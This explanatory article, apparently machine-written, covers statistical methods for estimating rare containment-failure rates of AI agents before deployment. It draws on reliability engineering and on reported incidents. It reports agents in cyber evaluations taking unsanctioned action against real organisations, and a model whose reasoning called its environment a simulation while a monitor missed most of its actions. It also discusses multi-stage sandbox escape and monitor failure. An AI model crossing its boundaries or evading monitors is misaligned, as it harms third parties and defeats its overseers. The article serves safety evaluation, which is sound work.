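# Estimating rare containment failure rates for long-running AI agents before deployment

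## What is being estimated, and why ordinary testing cannot see it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to finish a task. The model reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and calls another, until it stops or runs out of time. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually a tool call, together with the environment's response. A *run* is one complete execution from start to stop, and its *horizon* is the number of steps in it. Developers commonly put the agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and add narrower limits on which machines it may contact and whose credentials it may use. Each such limit is a boundary, and an action that crosses one is a *containment failure*.

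Before releasing an agent, a developer would like to know how often it will fail in this way. Ordinary tests can estimate this well enough when failures are common, but not when they are rare, because customers will start far more runs than the developer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models' traffic at billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a billion people ran agents continuously, a failure with odds of one in a billion per run would still keep happening. Statisticians and physicists faced this problem long before language models existed, in work on aircraft accidents, factory faults and molecular simulation, and they developed most of the tools for dealing with it.

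### The event needs an exact definition

An estimated failure rate depends heavily on what is counted and which runs are included. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), describes an exercise for which several different figures are all correct. The institute had agents attempt a capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercise, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total. The number of sandbox escapes was zero, because the agents went out through the connection that the testers had opened. The number of cases of confirmed real-world harm was also zero, because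 the most serious attempts failed. For one model alone, Mythos 5, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure of nine runs in 43, or 21%.

Boundary crossings also vary in severity. In a separate assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic took the transcript of a run in which its model Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, restarted the model from key points and sampled new continuations. In 48% of these, the model only read pages or user data on the company's site. In a further 21%, it wrote data, tried to bypass the login or scanned for weaknesses. The failure rate is therefore 69% if any contact counts as a failure, but 21% if only interference does. A developer might also reasonably count blocked attempts, because a firewall may not hold next time, but attempted crossings are a different event from successful ones and have a higher rate.

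Researchers often measure a stand-in when the event they care about is hard to check. Jones and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a model would give useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They used three proxies: the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, the probability of a telling keyword inside that sentence, and the share of freely sampled answers that contained the keyword. The keyword is only part of the sentence, so its probability is necessarily higher than that of the whole sentence.

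Someone then has to read the transcripts, and for long runs the reader is usually another language model, called a judge. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) compared two judge models with human annotators on agents facing fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some of the disagreement came from agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. The humans failed these agents for partial compliance, while some judges passed them because the harm was incomplete.

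Errors on this scale overwhelm the estimate when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, a million runs will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. When AISI tested whether models spontaneously sabotage research, it reviewed its non-zero rates by hand and attributed them to errors by the judge. Missed failures are worse, because nobody rereads a run that the judge has passed. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in a serious incident when it could see the model's written reasoning, which called the environment a simulation. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

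From here on, a run counts as failed if at least one action crosses a boundary, however little harm follows. Blocked attempts do not count. A *failure-free record* is a set of test runs in which the reviewers detected no such action. This is slightly weaker than saying that none occurred, because reviewers can miss one.

### The failure probability, and the population behind it

Let Φ equal 1 for a run that contains a containment failure and 0 for any other run. The *failure probability* p is the average of Φ over a stated population of runs, which equals the chance that a run picked at random from that population fails. Yang and colleagues use the same construction for language-model outputs and stress that Φ can be any yes-or-no property of the whole sequence. One of their examples is whether an agent's tool calls together destroy valuable files.

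The failure probability depends on the population of runs as well as on the event being counted. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating rare policy violations, considers a fleet of users of whom a fraction η are adversarial. Applied to runs, this makes the overall failure probability, p, equal to (1 − η) times the rate among ordinary users plus η times the rate among adversaries. If those rates are one in 10 million and one in 10,000, p is about 1.1 in a million with 1% adversaries and about 5.1 in a million with 5%, even though the agent is the same. The population also includes the agent's configuration. AISI tested with the developers' cyber filters off, so its 8% applies to agents without filters on hard hacking tasks, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

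If each of n runs fails with probability p, the expected number of failed runs is np. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np. At np = 1 it is about 63%. When the runs have different failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Jones and colleagues multiply the separate chances of success and subtract the product from 1.

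As a running example, suppose a developer tests an agent in 3,000 runs of 500 steps each, and the reviewers detect no containment failure. The developer then plans to deploy it for 1,000,000 runs of 2,000 steps each. Deployment will have about 333 times as many runs, each four times as long, for a total of 2 billion steps against 1.5 million in testing. Agents already run this long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the Opus 4.7 run went past 2,000 actions. The model spent about the first 1,800 on its proper target, so a test that stopped at step 500 would have shown no containment failure.

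Leave the difference in length aside for a moment and suppose that the same p holds in both settings.

| Failure probability per run | Chance of any failure in 3,000 test runs | Expected failures in 1,000,000 deployed runs | Chance of at least one in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 1 | 63% |

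An agent in the top row would complete the 3,000-run test without a failure about three times in four, and would then fail about 100 times in use. A clean test still rules out some higher values of p, which the next section identifies.

### Naive sampling and its error

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the agent n times under ordinary conditions, count the failures k, and report k/n. This is *naive sampling*, or direct Monte Carlo. On average it gives the right answer. The trouble is the spread. A single Φ has variance p(1 − p), so the mean of n independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/n and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

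√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the test collects. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For an event of probability one in a million, the test would need about 100 million runs. At 10 hours a run, the low end of Anthropic's range, that is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of running time, which could be split across machines. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes naive sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9.

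Even a large sample can give an imprecise estimate of a rare failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 sampled outputs from one version of a fine-tuned model. The relative error is about 1/√8, or 35%, and an exact 95% interval runs from roughly 3.5 to 15.8 failures in 100,000. Many of the smaller batches in the same work contained 512 outputs. At this rate, a batch of that size would contain 0.04 failures on average, so nearly all such batches would contain none.

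The estimates are also usually too low and occasionally far too high. If p is one in a million, 3,000 runs give an estimate of exactly zero 99.7% of the time. In the remaining 0.3%, they give an estimate of at least one in 3,000, more than 300 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but no single set of 3,000 runs can produce one close to p. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the direct estimate will almost certainly be zero for a sufficiently improbable event.

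A developer cannot easily solve the problem by training a second model to recognise runs that are heading for failure either. Such a model needs examples of failure, and Yang and colleagues note that ordinary testing produces only one in every 1/p runs on average, where p is the probability that a run fails.

### What the formulas assume about the runs

The calculations of the chance of at least one failure and the 1/√(np) error both assume that runs are *independent and identically distributed*. Identically distributed means that every run comes from the same mixture of tasks, environments and model settings. Independent means that knowing the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another.

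Agent runs may not be independent, because one run can affect later ones. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages online with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them. A shared flaw in the set-up can also cause failures in several runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists six runs out of 141,006 that reached real systems, and four of the six came from a single evaluation. With such dependence, the expected count is still np if p is correct, but the error formula no longer holds because it assumes independent runs. If failures arrive in batches of ten, 100 failures amount to ten separate events, and the relative error is about 32% instead of 10%.

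*Stationarity* is the related property that the distribution does not change over time. A model update, a new tool or a new kind of customer can break it between runs. Within a run, it applies to the *hazard*, which is the chance of a containment failure at a given step, given the history so far and no failure yet. If the hazard rises during a task, it is not stationary, and the first 500 steps are a poor guide to the next 1,500. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They add that a beta test can partly close a gap between test and deployment queries but cannot deal with changes over time.

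### Three sources of randomness

Two runs of one agent can differ because the task differs, the environment behaves differently, or the model makes different choices in the same situation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes corresponding sources of variation: ambiguous or incomplete task specifications; delays, rate limits and unstable responses from outside services; and randomness in the model's choice of words.

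That last source is built into how language models produce text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how widely it draws. In practice, output varies even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs, repeating each of twelve combinations of model, temperature and surrounding software ten times. The share of tasks solved varied between identical repetitions at temperature zero, and for one pairing of model and software it varied more at zero than at 0.6. These figures measure task success, but the same token choices determine whether an agent crosses a boundary.

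Testers can control the environment more easily. Seah and colleagues wrote their simulated tools by hand because tools imitated by a language model gave different outputs from one run to the next. The handwritten tools made comparisons fairer but also removed variation that a deployed agent would meet.

The sources need to be considered separately because a developer can spend a test budget on any of them. Jones and colleagues hold a query fixed, sample many outputs, and call the fraction that shows the behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. By analogy, each task has its own failure probability, and p is the average of these over all tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails on such a task one time in ten and never fails on the others. Then p is one in 10,000. A developer who runs 3,000 different tasks once each has a 26% chance of seeing a failure. One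 who runs 30 tasks 100 times each has a 3% chance, because the 30 will probably include no dangerous task. Both plans produce 0.3 failures on average, because if the 30 tasks do include a dangerous one, about ten of its 100 runs will fail.

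## What a record of zero failures proves

A clean test rules out the values of p that would have made a clean result unlikely. To find them, choose a small number α, usually 0.05, and set the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, equal to it:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

After 3,000 runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, the probability of failure per run, is 0.000998. An agent with a higher p would pass the same test less than 5% of the time.

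When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)^n is close to −np, so the bound is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in a 1983 article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, as long as the report covers more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

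In the running example, the bound is about 0.001 per run, so the expected number of failures in a million deployed runs of the same length as the tests could be as high as about 1,000. The planned runs are four times as long, which the next section covers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs.

The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many tests. An agent with p = 0.001 has about a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-run test without a failure, so a developer who tested twenty such agents would expect about one clean record. A similar problem arises when a developer patches an agent after each failure and restarts the count, because if the patches do nothing, each restart is another chance to pass by luck.

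The method also works for tests with some failures. The *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound is the failure rate p at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability α. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula above. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the 95% bound to about 0.0016, and two raise it to 0.0021.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether a buyer should accept a control policy that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The policies were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The researchers tested four policies on each of three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 episodes per setting. They reset the simulator and drew fresh random noise for each episode to keep the episodes independent. One policy never broke its safety limit in 10,000 episodes, which taken alone gives a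 90% bound of 0.00023. But the researchers wanted a single guarantee covering a grid of noise settings, so they divided the 10% error allowance among the settings. With nine settings, the bound becomes about 0.00045, in line with the 0.0004 they report.

A bound on the failure rate from a test with zero failures applies only under the test's conditions. A policy steering a simulated car completed its task in all 10,000 noise-free episodes. When the researchers added random noise, scaled to 5% of each sensor reading's range, the policy failed in 70% of episodes.

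### Missed failures and repeated scenarios

If reviewers catch only a share s of failed runs, they flag a run with probability ps, where p is the failure rate. A clean record over n runs then bounds ps at about 3/n, so the bound on p is about 3/(ns). If reviewers catch half of the failures, the bound on p doubles.

A developer can estimate s by planting known failures among the transcripts. If the reviewers catch all 20 of 20 planted failures, s is at least 0.05^(1/20), or 86%, with 95% confidence. The bound for the running example then rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0012. Each of the two bounds may be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined bound is guaranteed only 90% confidence. The combined bound is also pessimistic because it assumes the worst plausible value of both quantities at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding pessimism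 in this way.

Planted failures also have to resemble real ones. If reviewers cannot recognise a kind of boundary crossing, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on how often it happens.

Repeating scenarios causes a different problem. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 50 repeats of 60 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails. Runs after the first of each scenario then add no information, so the developer has only 60 independent observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. If a dangerous scenario instead causes a failure one time in ten, 50 repeats will almost certainly produce at least one failure. The bound on the share of dangerous scenarios is still about 4.9%, but only a tenth of runs on those scenarios fail, so the bound on p is about 0.5%.

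| What lies behind the 3,000 clean runs | 95% bound on p | Expected failures in a million runs, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, every failure caught | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Independent runs, half of failures caught | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Independent runs, one failure in ten caught | 1% | 10,000 |
| 60 scenarios, dangerous ones fail one time in ten | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| 60 scenarios, scenario decides the outcome | 4.9% | 49,000 |

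A developer cannot tell from a record of zero failures which row applies, because repeats that all succeeded don't show how much scenarios differ. Another 50 repeats of the same 60 scenarios would leave the last row at 4.9%, while running 3,000 different scenarios once each would lower it to 0.1%.

### How much the answer depends on prior beliefs

The 95% bound does not mean that p has a 95% probability of lying below it. That claim needs a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what someone believes about p before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean record, and rescales the result to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

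Beta distributions make the arithmetic easy. A Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and after n clean runs the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The chance that the next run fails is then a/(a + b + n). Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of p is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, and it puts more weight near zero. The table compares both with a confident prior, Beta(1, 100,000), whose mean is about one failure in 100,000 runs.

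| Prior | Expected failures in a million runs, after 3,000 clean ones | 95% upper limit on p | Chance that all million runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 333 | 0.0010 | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys | 167 | 0.00064 | 5.5% |
| Confident | 9.7 | 0.00003 | 9.3% |

The expected number of failures differs by a factor of two between the two "no knowledge" priors, and the chance of no failures differs by a factor of 18. Under the confident prior, the expected number was ten before the test, and 3,000 clean runs barely changed it.

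*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that one common way to express ignorance, shrinking the prior's parameters towards zero so that the data dominate, breaks down when no failures have been observed. The posterior then has no finite total and cannot produce a forecast. The paper instead uses a flat prior on the failure rate, which implies that after a failure-free period of any length, the chance of another failure-free period just as long is 50%.

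*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should state what they know, because different uninformative priors lead to conflicting advice. It adds that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when used in a later calculation. For example, treating 0.001 as the true rate would lead the developer to plan for 1,000 failures. If a monitor then found only 300, that would look like a sign of safety.

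### Taking the worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Few people can describe a whole distribution over p. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) instead ask the assessor only to state a confidence of 1 − x that p is at most y. Many priors fit that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* finds the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate.

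Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x at p = 1, where every run fails. The chance of failure on the next run is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

This is harsh because it assumes that failure is certain if the claimed bound on p is wrong. To use a figure of 0.001, someone must be 99.91% sure that p is below 0.0001.

Clean runs help quickly, since even one of them rules out p = 1. After n clean runs, the worst prior still has two points, but the pessimistic one moves down to a value z that could plausibly have survived the test. The chance of failure on the next run becomes

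[y(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x]

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. Suppose the developer in the running example is 90% sure that p is at most one in 100,000. Before testing, the worst case is about 100,000 failures in a million runs. After 3,000 clean runs it is about 23. A developer who started only 50% sure would get about 103.

Further testing would never bring either figure below 10, because the worst prior has no weight below y. Bishop and colleagues suggest that one way past this floor is to give some prior probability to p being exactly zero. That can be reasonable for software simple enough to verify. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop the same idea for "possibly perfect" systems in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. In an agent's set-up, this idea suits a simple barrier,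 such as a machine with no network connection, much better than it suits the model itself.

The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Bishop and colleagues warn that the prior giving the highest chance of failure on the next run is generally not the one giving the lowest chance of surviving many runs, so an assessor has to search for the worst prior again for each quantity.

### The driving-miles comparison

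In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

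Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, redid the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They assumed an engineering goal ε, a hundred times safer than human drivers, and a prior confidence θ that the car meets it. To claim a weaker bound B with 95% posterior probability, the worst prior places θ at ε and the rest just above B. Setting the posterior probability to 95% gives, for small rates,

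n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (B − ε)

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million clean miles. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million, which is more than the classical method requires. At θ = 0.95 the formula gives zero, because the assessor already holds the belief that the test was supposed to support.

An agent developer who is 90% sure that p is below one in 100 million could claim that p is below one in a million after about 755,000 clean runs, instead of 3 million. After the example's 3,000 runs, the same developer could claim only that p is below about one in 4,000.

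Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of the car, which is a useful comparison for model updates. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles on the old version raise the requirement for the new one, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse.

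### Can testing alone establish a very low failure rate?

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. One was by Littlewood and Strigini, and the other was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. Both were about software in systems such as aircraft, and their reasoning has several premises that a critic can dispute separately.

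Aviation guidance asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. One response to such a strict requirement is to design the wider system so that the software can be less reliable. Bishop and colleagues describe this approach at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its protection software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. The reactor also had a simpler hardware safety system, and a review found that one failure in 1,000 demands was good enough for the software. Later tests supported that figure with high confidence.

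Testing time grows as the target failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli consider a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. They thought costs would rarely allow more than ten copies. They conceded an exception for systems that receive few inputs in real use and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can cover the same 1.1 million years of use in 16 days.

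AI agents are much easier to copy than flight computers. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, 3 million ten-hour runs would take 125 days, so a target of one in a million is expensive but possible. A target of one in a billion would take 342 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made much larger tests feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that decides pass or fail is correct. For agents, the second doubt concerns the detector's share s.

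If direct testing takes too long, a developer might extrapolate from how much past repairs improved reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach their target only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and each repair helps less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

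Another approach is to test parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input, the system's failure probability is about three in a trillion if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence at that level without observing joint failures, which are as rare as the event in question. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. An agent's sandbox and monitor may similarly fail together, since a model capable enough to defeat one on a given task may be more likely to defeat the other.

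*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the multiplication depends on its assumptions. It reanalyses a test in which Phuong and colleagues divided a dangerous task into four milestones and started a model ten times at each. All 40 attempts failed. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same claim holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never rises above the tested value, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail if a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed, because the agent is then as likely to pass two milestones as one.

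The last premise is that knowledge from outside the test cannot close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure and ask what prior would justify a median time to failure of a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have believed that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed later and partly by the same researchers, lets assessors use such knowledge without adding hidden optimism. It reduces the required testing only modestly unless the prior belief is already strong, as the factor of four in the driving example shows.

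The 1993 argument therefore holds for targets of one in a billion, but for agents, whether testing can demonstrate a rate of one in a million depends on its cost. Littlewood and Strigini point out that they never proposed a universal limit, although others often attribute a limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5 to them. They also reject the inference that, since no one can demonstrate a rate of 10^−9, regulators should accept good engineering practice instead. They think a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful because it lets people decide openly how much risk to accept.

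A developer can also collect the missing evidence during use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting a new system on a small scale and expanding as safe operation accumulates. With the uniform prior, an agent that has completed 3,000 clean runs has a 91% chance of completing another 300. If it does, the developer can release a slightly larger batch, and so on. Releasing in batches doesn't change the chance that every run up to a million stays clean, which is still only 0.3%, but it lets the developer stop at the first detected failure, before most of the million runs have started.

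## From single steps to long runs

The bound of 0.001 in the running example applies to runs of 500 steps. The deployed runs will have 2,000 steps, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to fail. To derive a bound for the longer runs, the developer has to assume something about the hazard at each step.

Let hₜ be the hazard at step t, averaged over all runs that reach step t without a failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same definition to study when agents end an episode by making a claim. An agent that reaches the 20-step limit without making a claim counts as *censored*, meaning only that the event had not happened by then. In a failure-free record of 500-step runs, every run is censored at step 500.

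To survive T steps, a run has to get through step 1, then step 2, and so on. The chance of surviving is therefore (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… up to step T, and the failure probability of the run is

p = 1 − ∏(1 − hₜ), with t running from 1 to T

This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each hₜ is conditional on the run having survived so far. p never exceeds the sum of the hazards, and is close to it when the hazards are small.

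### Where the calculation needs a constant hazard

If the hazard has the same value h at every step, the failure probability over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The developer's 3,000 clean runs contain 1.5 million steps, so h is at most about 2 in a million by the rule of three. The failure probability over 2,000 steps is then at most about 0.4%, or about 4,000 expected failures in a million runs.

The clean runs bound the average hazard over the first 500 steps at about 2 in a million, even if the hazard varies within them. They contain no information about the next 1,500 steps. For those steps, the calculation relies on the assumption of constancy, specifically that the average hazard is no higher than before. If it is higher, the answer changes a great deal.

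| Hazard after step 500, compared with the average before | Failure probability of a 2,000-step run, at the bound | Expected failures in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| The same | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Ten times | 3% | 30,000 |
| A hundred times | 26% | 260,000 |

Researchers have mostly studied how the hazard changes during agents' runs for failure at the task itself, not for containment failure. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that this hazard is the same for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, an agent's success rate halves with every fixed increase in task length, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after later data fitted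 a falling hazard better.

Success rates at different task lengths cannot show whether individual tasks become safer as they run, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao of the driving calculation). The average hazard can fall because of differences between tasks. Suppose one task in 100 has a 1% hazard per step and the others have none. At step 1 the average hazard is one in 10,000. By step 500 nearly all the runs on dangerous tasks have failed, and the average among the survivors is below one in a million, although no task has become safer.

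Differences of this kind would make the developer's 0.4% too high, which errs on the side of safety. If each run has its own constant hazard, the most dangerous runs tend to fail early, within the length that the developer tested. A hazard that rises within each run is more worrying, and differences between tasks can hide it. Zhao proves that, for the curves researchers usually fit, a success curve that seems to show a falling hazard is also compatible with a hazard that rises in every task, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish a falling hazard from a rising one because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models.

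Even that analysis depends on what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested it on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. The short version of each chain had 24 steps and the long version had 48, with the first 24 identical. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored about 31 percentage points lower on the first half of a 96-step chain than on the same 48 steps alone. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

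These were arithmetic puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But if longer tasks come with longer briefs or more files, the first 500 steps of a deployed run may already be more dangerous than the 500 steps in the tests.

The developer can avoid both assumptions by testing at full length. The same 1.5 million steps are enough for 750 runs of 2,000 steps. If all of them are clean, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/750), which is again 0.4%, but now it holds however the hazard varies within a run. However, the developer tries only 750 tasks instead of 3,000, so the test is more likely to miss a danger that lies in a few unusual tasks.

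Multiplying would also be safe if the developer had an upper bound on the hazard that held after every possible history. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for conversations with an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. If the chance of staying safe for one more turn is at least p in every safe state, the chance of staying safe for k turns is at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this guarantees about a 60% chance of staying safe for 10 turns, but only about 8% for 50. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because a system with no memory can match p^k exactly.

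Clean tests bound only the average hazard over the histories that came up in testing, so they do not provide such a cap. That average can be low even if the hazard is very high in a few histories, such as those in which a run has completed all but the last stage of a multi-stage containment failure.

### Failures that take several stages

To escape a sandbox, an agent might have to find a flaw in it, obtain a credential, open an outside connection and then use that connection. The hazard is zero until the agent has completed the first three stages, and after that it may be large. The hazard is therefore not constant, even if the difficulty of each stage stays the same from step to step.

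Suppose a containment failure requires completing k stages in order, each step has a chance q of completing the next stage, and the agent keeps its progress. When Tq is small, the chance of completing all k stages within T steps is about (Tq)^k/k!. With four stages, a run four times as long can therefore be up to 4⁴, or 256, times as likely to end in a containment failure.

In the running example, suppose the failure probability over 500 steps equals the developer's bound of 0.001. With four stages, 500q is then about 0.43. Over 2,000 steps, 2,000q is about 1.71, which is too large for the approximation, but the exact chance of completing four stages is 9.5%. A million runs of this length would produce about 95,000 failures, compared with 4,000 under a constant hazard.

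Testing the stages separately can reveal more than testing whole runs. Phuong and colleagues, whose 40 failed attempts appeared in the previous section, introduced the *milestone method* in 2024 to estimate how often an agent could complete a dangerous task that it almost never completes in full. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works. Testers start the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and then multiply the success rates:

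P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

The starting state can come from a human-written solution or from an earlier attempt in which the agent passed the previous milestone. Splitting, described below, also multiplies stage probabilities. When the task is to cross a boundary, passing a milestone brings the agent closer to a containment failure.

The method is much more precise than running the whole task. With N attempts at each milestone, the squared relative error is approximately the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N over the milestones, where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i. For N complete runs it is (1/p − 1)/N, where p is the product of the pᵢ, and Højmark and colleagues prove that this is never smaller than the sum. For example, if the agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, p is 1 in 10,000. A thousand complete runs then give a relative error of 316%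 and will probably contain no successes, while a thousand attempts at each milestone give a relative error of 19%.

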